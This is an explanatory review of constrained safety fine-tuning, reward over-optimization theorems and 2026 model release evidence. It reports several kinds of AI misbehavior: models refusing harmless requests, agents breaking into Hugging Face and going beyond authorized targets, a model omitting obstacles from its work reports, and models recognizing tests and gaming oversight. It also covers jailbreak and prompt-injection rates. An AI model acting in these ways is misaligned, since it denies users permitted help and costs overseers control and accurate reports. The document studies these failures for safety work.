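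The researchers also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the exponential version of RAD less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.0% of comparisons and more harmful in 19.9%, with the rest tied. It judged the equal-weight version less harmful in 38.0% and more harmful in 39.8%. The benefit on new prompts therefore seems to come from the extra weight on the worst responses, although results varied by several points across the three training runs.

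### SafeDPO: safety labels instead of costs

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the limit on every response. If harmful responses have a reward of minus infinity, the best policy, $\pi^\star$, gives them zero probability and weights the safe ones by their rewards in the usual way. In the three-answer example, this policy refuses 22% of the time and gives the safe answer 78% of the time.

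SafeDPO aims for this policy by editing the helpfulness comparisons before ordinary DPO training:

- If the preferred response is safe, the comparison stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is harmful and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are harmful, SafeDPO discards the comparison.

The method needs no reward model, cost model or sampling during training. Its theory assumes that rewards are bounded and that the reference policy gives safe responses a total probability of at least $\delta>0$ on every prompt. Kim and colleagues first consider a finite penalty $C$ for each harmful response. The best policy's harmful share is at most $\varepsilon$ if

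$$C\ge r_{\max}-r_{\min}+\beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the three-answer example, this gives a penalty of about 6.8 for a harmful share of 1%, close to the exact value of 6.1. As $C$ grows, the best policy approaches $\pi^\star$. Kim and colleagues prove that the edited comparisons give the same DPO loss as the infinite penalty would.

The optimal policy is safe only if the labels are correct and, as with PD-DPO, the comparisons cover all the relevant responses.

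SafeDPO also has an optional margin, $\Delta$, that widens the required gap between a safe response and a harmful one. *BSO* (2026) criticizes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, because the loss on such a pair is lowest when the harmful response has zero probability, whatever the margin. A real network never reaches zero probability, so the margin can still change the trained model. Setting $\Delta$ to 50 made the model less helpful.

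In the main test, a Beaver cost model classified about 97% of SafeDPO's responses as safe. Human annotators saw little difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, rating 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's. SafeDPO scored 0.499 for helpfulness and Safe RLHF scored 0.497. The starting model scored 0.868, but only 43% of its responses were safe.

### Refusals of harmless requests

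The differences were larger on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, resemble harmful ones. GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on harm comparisons | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
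| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave 31 fewer harmful responses than Safe RLHF but refused 23 more harmless requests. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how severe the harms are and how often users ask harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The extra refusals probably arise because the network's shared parameters carry refusals over from harmful prompts to similar harmless ones. Kim and colleagues attribute them to the hard constraint, but their formula implies that this constraint has no effect on a prompt whose possible responses are all safe. An average constraint does affect such prompts, because $\lambda$ favors lower-cost responses even when all are safe. The table also has only one setting per method, and a stricter limit might have made Safe RLHF both safer and more prone to refuse.

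RePO raised the average reward in both of its experiments, so by that measure it did not reduce helpfulness. However, its test prompts came from safety datasets, and the results don't show how often it refuses harmless requests.

### The case for keeping an average constraint

An average constraint is much easier to solve because finding the best policy only requires finding a single number, $\lambda$. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this to avoid fine-tuning. They find $\lambda$ from the reference model's responses, much as MoCAN does. The unchanged model then writes several responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$. Developers can change the limit on average cost without retraining.

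Limits on individual responses also depend heavily on where the cost model places zero. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model got 14% of safety labels wrong. RePO does not penalize a response with a cost of −0.1, even though the cost model could easily have misclassified it. An ordinary penalty still favors responses whose costs are further below zero.

Developers can avoid most safety compensation and keep the convenient mathematics by giving harmful responses a cost of 1 and safe ones a cost of 0. The average cost is then the share of harmful responses, and a very safe response cannot offset a harmful one. Peng and colleagues warn that strong duality is likely to fail for strict constraints because strict feasibility may not hold. This problem arises when the limit is zero, but with a limit of 1%, a policy that almost always refuses harmful requests stays strictly below the limit.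 Developers can check the trained model by counting harmful responses on held-out prompts. As with any average over prompts, a model can meet this limit and still fail on a rare kind of request.

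## Theorems on what constrained fine-tuning cannot secure

Two problems remain whatever form the constraint takes. The scores that define harm come from a model that makes mistakes, and fine-tuning makes harmful responses rarer but not impossible. Researchers have proved negative theorems about both.

### Over-optimization of a learned score

A policy trained on a learned score drifts toward responses whose learned score is too high. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, called over-optimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while quality as people would judge it improves for a while and then often declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this by replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward model and training smaller proxy models on its preferences. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, its gold score rose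 roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell.

The damage from errors in the score depends on how the errors relate to the behavior that training favors, and some errors cause no decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy adding the same constant to every reward still ranks responses correctly.

A limit on the learned cost can leave the true cost too high even when penalizing the first always lowers the second. Suppose the true costs of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. The cost model adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 3, and reward is unrelated to either. Penalizing the learned cost then lowers the average true cost and the average error in proportion to their variances, 16 and 9. When the average learned cost has fallen by 5 points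 to meet a limit of zero, the average true cost has fallen by only 3.2 points, to 1.8. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ stops at 64% of the value that would bring the average true cost to zero. A limit of about −2.8 on the learned cost would correct this, but developers would have to know the size of the errors to choose it.

### How much optimization the data can support

More comparisons make a score more accurate, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that after $M$ comparisons, a policy at KL divergence $K$ from the reference policy can gain at most

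$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit in terms of $K$ holds because a policy close to the reference policy cannot concentrate on the very best responses. The limit in terms of $M$ holds because comparisons carry no information about responses outside the dataset. At most $2M$ responses appear in it, about $2pM$ of them relevant, and the largest of $n$ normal variables grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

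Developers should therefore let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify increasing the KL divergence by only about 2.3.

The theorem explains why the gain in true reward is limited, but not the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Its proof assumes a proxy that is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models are less accurate, so optimizing them harder can lower it.

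In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the highest gold score they could reach on 128 new prompts by using it to select responses. When the labels had no noise, a formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation, but for the smallest proxy a formula based on $\log M$ fitted about equally well. They reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a policy, and they used no human judges. They also measured only rewards, so it is unclear whether learned costs follow the same law.

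### When a KL penalty gives no protection

The KL penalty is meant to limit the damage from scoring errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail completely when the errors have heavy tails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The learned reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$. The theorem states that if $U$ is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target mean of $U$ and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within that divergence of the reference policy.

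The proof makes extreme scores slightly more common. It picks a high threshold $t$, raises the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average score rises by about $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of responses now scores at least $t$. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. The table shows this for $c=10$ and a tail of $t^{-3}$, with an exponential tail for comparison.

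| Threshold $t$ | Responses scoring above $t$ | KL divergence, tail $t^{-3}$ | KL divergence, tail $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy on all but one response in 100,000, so its true utility hardly changes. But its average learned reward is at least 10 points higher. With an exponential tail, the same gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10.

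The result also applies to costs, where the dangerous errors make a response look far safer than it is. If learned costs have a heavy tail at the low end, a policy can meet any limit on the average cost while answering almost every prompt as the reference model would. For example, if the reference model's average cost is 5, a policy can meet a limit of zero by giving a response with a learned cost of −5,000 one time in a thousand. Rectified penalties such as RePO's prevent this, as does restricting costs to between 0 and 1.

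### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores on random tokens had a heavy tail, but its scores on the chat model's texts showed no sign of one.

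They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would add about 13 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward. Catastrophic Goodhart requires the opposite, a large increase in average reward for a small increase in KL divergence.

The evidence is reassuring about these two models, but it is limited. Samples of this size provide little information about scores that occur once in a million responses, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The researchers measured the tails of the reward, not of the error, and did not test cost models. They acknowledge that future reward models could have heavier tails.

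The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence. Developers can rule out the problem by using bounded scores, as most of the positive theorems already assume. But a bound can remove real differences, such as that between a serious harm and a catastrophic one.

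Changing the penalty is another option. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence. At order 2, this is

$$\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2\big].$$

Squaring the ratio produces a large penalty when training turns very rare responses into merely rare ones. In the three rows of the table, the Rényi divergence for the tail $t^{-3}$ rises from 9.2 to 13.8 and then 18.4, while the KL divergence falls toward zero. The paper proves that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the learned reward finite even for some heavy-tailed distributions. In its experiments, which included artificial heavy tails and attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties brought the learned reward closer to the gold reward than KL penalties did. A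 Rényi penalty limits how much errors can inflate the score, which can still be inaccurate.

### Errors that depend on the response

Kwa and colleagues also give a positive result for light-tailed errors $X$ that are independent of true utility $V$. If $V$ has no upper bound, reducing the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ makes the policy's true utility grow without limit. The last step of their proof assumes the conclusion, but a short argument proves the result when the tails are thinner than any exponential. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$, so true utility improves as much as it would without errors.

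This seems to conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that in real reward models, the errors depend on true utility. In their example, true utility $V$ is normally distributed with variance 1. The error has mean 0 and variance 4 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Nearly all responses with very high learned rewards then have a mediocre $V$ and a large error. The paper states that the average utility of these responses approaches 0, but it approaches 1, because a higher $V$ within that range makes a very high learned reward easier to reach. The conclusion still holds, since true utility stops improving however hard we optimize.

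A cost model could have errors of this kind if it were accurate on blunt refusals and open compliance but unreliable on partial answers. Training would then favor partial answers whose cost the model underestimates.

### Using constraints against over-optimization

Constraints can also limit how far training pushes a learned score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched the original reply, and the other whether the intent matched. When they maximized either reward alone without a KL penalty, an independent evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward's value where the evaluation score peaked its proxy point.

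The paper's best method minimizes the KL divergence from the reference model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. The Lagrange multipliers can be negative, so the method can push a reward down as well as up. It had a higher final evaluation score than ordinary PPO and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the proxy points 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Because the rewards interacted, proxy points found jointly worked better than those found separately.

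The remedy requires some access to the true objective, because developers cannot find a proxy point from the learned reward alone. Moskovitz and colleagues used a mixture of automatic text metrics as the true objective, with no human evaluation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a reward model based on a language model, and again used a gold model to find the proxy point.

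Safe RLHF provides part of this protection for its cost model, because $\lambda$ falls once the average cost is below the limit. But the method does not cap the helpfulness score, so only the KL penalty restrains over-optimization of it. Collecting new judgments between rounds, as Dai and colleagues did, also helps. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on new feedback slows over-optimization, but the gains shrink with each round.

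### Why finite scores leave some harm behind

Even with perfect scores, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy can produce. Let $s(x,y)$ be the combined score, which includes the penalty for cost, and suppose it always lies between $-B$ and $B$. In the formula for the best policy, the exponential weight is then at least $e^{-B/\beta}$, while the normalizing sum $Z(x)$ is at most $e^{B/\beta}$. Therefore

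$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\ge\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-2B/\beta}.$$

If the reference probability is 0.0001 and $B/\beta=2$, the remaining probability is at least $0.0001\times e^{-4}\approx0.0000018$, or about 1,800 in a billion responses. The same bound holds for any set of harmful responses and for each prompt separately. On a prompt where the reference model almost always responds harmfully, the best policy would still do so at least 1.8% of the time.

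The size of this floor depends heavily on the scores. If rewards and costs reach 20, the limit on cost is zero, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, then $B=40$ and the factor is $e^{-800}$, or about $10^{-347}$. The floor is still positive, but nobody would ever see such a response, so the formula cannot explain why people judged 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses harmful. More likely causes are the limit on average cost, errors in the scores and imperfect training.

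The floor comes from finite scores, not from the KL penalty. Removing a set of responses with total reference probability $p$ and rescaling the rest produces a KL divergence of only $-\log(1-p)$, or about 0.0001 when $p=0.0001$. The ideal policy in SafeDPO removes responses this way, although an ordinary network can only approach it. Developers can set probabilities to zero by discarding unlikely tokens during sampling, but a harmful response may consist entirely of likely tokens.

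### Support-preserving alignment and filters

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, state the same point without bounds on the scores. They call a change to a model support-preserving if every response that was possible before remains possible afterward. Their first theorem proves that if harmful responses had a total probability above zero before such a change, they still do afterward, because the total is a sum of positive terms. The theorem does not show how large the total is.

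They then ask whether an external filter can remove the remaining harm if it can query the model only $q$ times per prompt. They claim that for any $q$ there is some positive harm rate that no such filter can get below. This is false as stated, because a filter that replaces every response with a fixed refusal lets no harm through. The claim does hold if the filter must return one of the $q$ responses it has sampled, since all of them might be harmful. But if 0.1% of responses to each prompt are harmful and $q=4$, a filter that recognizes harm perfectly would have to return a harmful response only once in a trillion times.

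Recognizing harm is the harder problem. Dutt and colleagues argue that, if standard cryptography is secure, there are models whose harmful responses depend on a hidden feature that no efficient filter can detect. For these models, no efficient filter can match an ideal one that removes exactly the harmful responses. They construct special models for this argument and do not show that harmful responses in real language models depend on such a feature. A filter could still avoid harm by refusing too much.

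In their experiments, simple filters sampled several responses to adversarial prompts and chose one. These are the results for the filter that picked the response with the lowest keyword-based risk score:

| Model size | Harmful, 1 query | Harmful, 16 queries | Harmful, 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

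Dutt and colleagues conclude that the rates level off above zero. The improvement does slow, but the largest model's rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, the most they tested. They also used keyword rules to decide which responses counted as harmful, so some of the remaining rate may be labeling error. They caution against treating these rates as lower bounds for other systems.

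### Rare behavior that a prompt can bring back

A behavior that is rare on average across prompts can still be likely on a particular prompt. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that if fine-tuning makes a bad behavior rare without removing it, some prompt makes the model behave badly again. The proof uses a framework called behavior expectation bounds, which scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behavior and measures a model by its expected score.

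The theorem treats the model as a mixture of two components:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The bad component $P_-$ has a weight $\alpha>0$, which may be tiny, and an expected score of at most $\gamma<0$. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, according to how probable it is under each component. If the components differ enough, a suitable prompt can outweigh any initial rarity. Let $d$ be the minimum difference between them, measured as KL divergence per sentence. Then some prompt brings the model's expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, and the number of sentences it needs is

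$$\frac1d\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\Big).$$

Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only $6.9/d$ sentences. Wolf and colleagues also prove versions of this result for models with fixed safety instructions and for systems that pick the best of $n$ responses. Both measures increase the required length but don't remove the vulnerability.

The theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. A nonzero probability of bad behavior is not enough. If a model writes a harmful sentence one time in a million regardless of what came before, no prompt makes harm more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because the probability of a long, mostly harmful text falls toward zero with length, so the model contains no persistently bad component of fixed weight. The theorem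 also assumes that the model's parameters stay fixed and that prompts can be as long as necessary. It does not cover separate systems that monitor or block conversations.

Real language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, which makes the mixture assumption more plausible than in this example. Wolf and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 13B chat for two behaviors, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. The model's behavior changed with prompt length roughly as predicted, but they could not extract the model's actual components and used separately fine-tuned models instead. Neither behavior involves giving dangerous instructions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the harms that Safe RLHF targets.

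Wolf and colleagues' estimate of $d$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the model before fine-tuning. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt needed to bring it back. The theorem appears to have no published rebuttal, but they leave open whether real models divide into components in this way.

### What the positive theorems still guarantee

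These results are all consistent with correct theorems about average cost over a fixed distribution of prompts. The 1,800 harmful responses in a billion would easily satisfy a limit of 1%. Suppose one prompt always makes a model respond harmfully, but accounts for only one in ten million prompts in the test distribution. It adds 0.00001 percentage points to the harmful share, and a test on 4,000 prompts would miss it more than 99.9% of the time. The model could correctly pass the HC-RLHF test and still respond harmfully every time a user sends that prompt.

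These theorems also hold for learned cost when the cost model makes errors. But meeting the cost limit then does not prove that people would find the model equally safe. A small KL divergence does not prove it either, unless something is known about the errors. If people judge the model's responses to held-out prompts, errors in the cost model do not affect the measurement, and a confidence bound on the share of responses they judge harmful holds regardless of how the model was trained.

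The theorems behind RePO and SafeDPO hold for ideal policies, but the term "zero harm" does not apply to a trained network. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues doesn't prove that every model has a prompt within its length limit that brings bad behavior back. Developers therefore have to search for such prompts, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

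## Release decisions in 2026: the evidence developers use

With each major model, OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model and what they found. In the cards from September 2026, they support their claims about safety training with experiments. These experiments are more varied than the original evaluation of the Beaver models, but they have the same main difficulty, which is that a developer has to infer from a limited set of tests how a model will behave with everyone who uses it.

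### Harmful requests to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a test using conversations based on difficult cases from real use that OpenAI's existing models were not yet handling well. The main measure is the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's safety policies allow. OpenAI runs the test without the separate safeguards that protect the released product, so the results describe the trained model itself. It reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI acknowledges that the error rates do not estimate how often Astra responds harmfully in everyday use, because the cases are unusually hard.

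Some of the hardest conversations are about self-harm and violence. The model typically has to infer the user's intent from the whole exchange because no single message reveals it. A limit on the harmfulness scores of single question-and-answer pairs, like the one in Safe RLHF, does not cover this kind of harm.

OpenAI also tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, and OpenAI reports the results with 95% confidence intervals. Astra refused far more often than its predecessors, but the comparison favors Astra because the attacks were written to beat the earlier models. In an extreme case, two models each fail on a random 5% of attacks, and the tester keeps only the attacks that beat the older one. The older model then fails on all of them and the newer one on 5%, although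 the two are equally robust. OpenAI notes that low scores for the earlier models are expected for this reason.

A second jailbreak test avoids most of this bias because its attackers adapt over several turns to the model being tested. The model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra again improved on earlier models, against attackers quite different from those used in training.

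A model that resists almost every attack can still be likely to fail if an attacker tries many times. In a prompt injection attack, a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the model. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, reducing the failure rate by a factor of 18, to 0.21%. But if attempts succeed independently at that rate, an attacker has a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000.

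### Tests of whether Astra stays within its limits

In the card, OpenAI also lists tests of what Astra does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. These cover whether it respects warnings and automatic reviews, whether it deceives users about its coding work, and how it behaves in realistic workplaces. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, ran external evaluations of alignment.

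One test grew out of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

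The improvement is too large to be chance unless the test was tiny. The number of runs determines how low a failure rate the test can establish. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3%, and 1,000 would show that it is below about 0.3%. Those limits apply only to tasks like those in the test. On September 9, OpenAI revised the card to explain how this test relates to Astra's training and to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

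In another test, closer to actual use, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The precision of this result depends on the number of flags, not the number of tasks. If Sol had 20 flags and Astra 10, a 95% interval for the ratio of Astra's flags to Sol's would run from about 0.23 to 1.07, which is consistent with no improvement. With 200 and 100, it would run from about 0.39 to 0.64. Both counts omit misbehavior that was not flagged, and the work of OpenAI employees may differ from that of its customers.

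### Claude Opus 5.5: better on some harms, worse on others

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 5, on many kinds of harm. The overall performance was broadly comparable, with differences in both directions:

| Test | Opus 5.5 compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Single requests | Slightly fewer harmless responses, mainly about illegal substances |
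| Conversations about biological weapons | Better |
| Conversations about tracking and surveillance | Worse |
| Conversations about influence operations | Worse |
| Child safety and mental health | Comparable |
| Election integrity | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |
| Political even-handedness | Slightly better |

Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests. When it worked as an agent without the production safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Constrained fine-tuning is supposed to manage this trade-off between helpfulness and harm.

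Anthropic released Opus 5.5 even though it did worse than the previous model on at least surveillance and influence operations. A cautious reading of constrained RLHF would suggest a stricter rule, with one constraint per category, each requiring, as Huang and colleagues do, that the new model be no worse than the previous one. Opus 5.5 would fail that rule. It might have met a single constraint on average harm, because its gains on biological weapons could offset the losses. In the card, Anthropic weighs the categories by judgment and also counts safeguards outside the model.

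The main evidence on alignment is an automated behavioral audit that puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved its best scores to date and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside its permitted boundaries. Anthropic had broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but it acknowledges that the testing still has limits. The scores compare the model with earlier ones and do not by themselves show that the remaining rate of bad behavior is acceptable.

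The announcement also names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR states that its summary does not assess alignment. It worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The evaluation is therefore an outside check on the model's research abilities, but not independent evidence that safety training worked.

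Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It had raised this rating from "very low" in the card for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, after incidents that occurred during cybersecurity evaluations rather than in the planned alignment tests.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the release had been due in October and that internal tests had found problems with safety and alignment. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

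OpenAI had reported only weeks earlier that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target in the test based on the Hugging Face incident. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 may have been different or harder, so the two results need not contradict. But they are a reason not to assume a good result for one version will hold for the next.

The decision also shows that experiments are best at disproving claims. A few clear failures are enough to reject the claim that a model reliably stays within its limits, even without a theory of how it was trained. HC-RLHF can similarly return "No Solution Found", but its rule is fixed in advance and compares one number with a limit. OpenAI's explanation, as Bloomberg quotes it, describes a model that fell short of what the company wanted and gives no numerical threshold.

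OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main findings of its system card. The new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI also found that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests.

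The omission of obstacles is similar to one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, which was how the model communicates about its work. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 on this problem and still worse than GPT-6. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so it does not show how much the problem had to be reduced before OpenAI was willing to release the model.

### When the model recognizes a test

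All of these results assume that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test, makes this assumption doubtful. Training can encourage the problem. Expected reward and expected cost depend only on what the policy does in training. If the model can tell that every training scenario is artificial, then a policy that is careful everywhere and one that is careful only in artificial scenarios receive the same expected reward and cost, so no choice of the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ can favor one over the other.

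Recent models show more evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects figures from Anthropic's automated audits. An investigator reviewed each transcript using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice.

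| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

To see what such a figure could do to a test result, let $a$ be the share of transcripts in which the model recognizes the test, $h_T$ its rate of misbehavior in those transcripts, and $h_D$ its rate in the others. The tester observes

$$h=a\,h_T+(1-a)\,h_D.$$

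If the model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, its failure rate when it does not recognize one is $h_D=h/(1-a)$, where $h$ is the observed failure rate and $a$ is the fraction of transcripts in which it recognizes the test. With $a=0.43$, an observed rate of 1% means that $h_D$ is 1.75%. If 1,000 transcripts contain no failures, only 570 of them provide evidence about ordinary behavior, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%.

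That would be a modest correction, but it assumes that the model recognizes all kinds of scenario as tests equally often. The most dangerous scenarios may be the least like ordinary use, and so the easiest to recognize. If a model recognized 99% of these and behaved well in every one, its misbehavior in real situations of the same kind could be 100 times as common as in the test, and collecting more transcripts would not reveal the error.

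The model's awareness of being tested might also be harmless. The audit scores show that it affected some choice, but they don't show that the model would otherwise have chosen worse. cheema's main objection is that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior. Estimating it would require comparing the model's behavior in the same scenarios with and without the awareness. The important property for a release decision is that behavior stays the same in both cases, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. A model that recognized every test could still be safe if it behaved no differently as a result.

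OpenAI measures a related behavior called verbalized metagaming, which means that the model's written reasoning discusses the grading, rewards or monitoring it expects. If the model acts on this reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. These two categories separate noticing a test from exploiting it, but the measurement misses any reasoning the model does not write down. Anthropic's internal readouts can in principle detect some of that unwritten reasoning, if researchers interpret them correctly.

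OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi argues that similar alignment scores therefore indicate that alignment has worsened, because the newer model's scores are more likely to be misleading. That is possible, but we would also expect similar scores if the newer model noticed more often that it was being tested but behaved the same whether or not it noticed.

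### What a safety case would have to show

System cards present many results but leave out much of the reasoning that connects them to the release decision. Safety cases, which come from safety-critical industries, include that reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

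For alignment training, the argument would need at least four claims:

1. The tests measure what people mean by harm, and the judges, whether people or models, score it accurately.
2. The rate of harmful behavior in the tests is low enough, after allowing for chance.
3. The test scenarios represent real use, including deliberate attacks.
4. The model behaves the same way when it does not recognize a test.

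Of the four claims, a held-out test with a confidence bound supports only the one about the rate of harmful behavior. Even if each claim had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are right could be as low as 80%. The claim about recognizing tests is currently the hardest to support, because models' awareness of being tested is rising and its effect is largely unmeasured.

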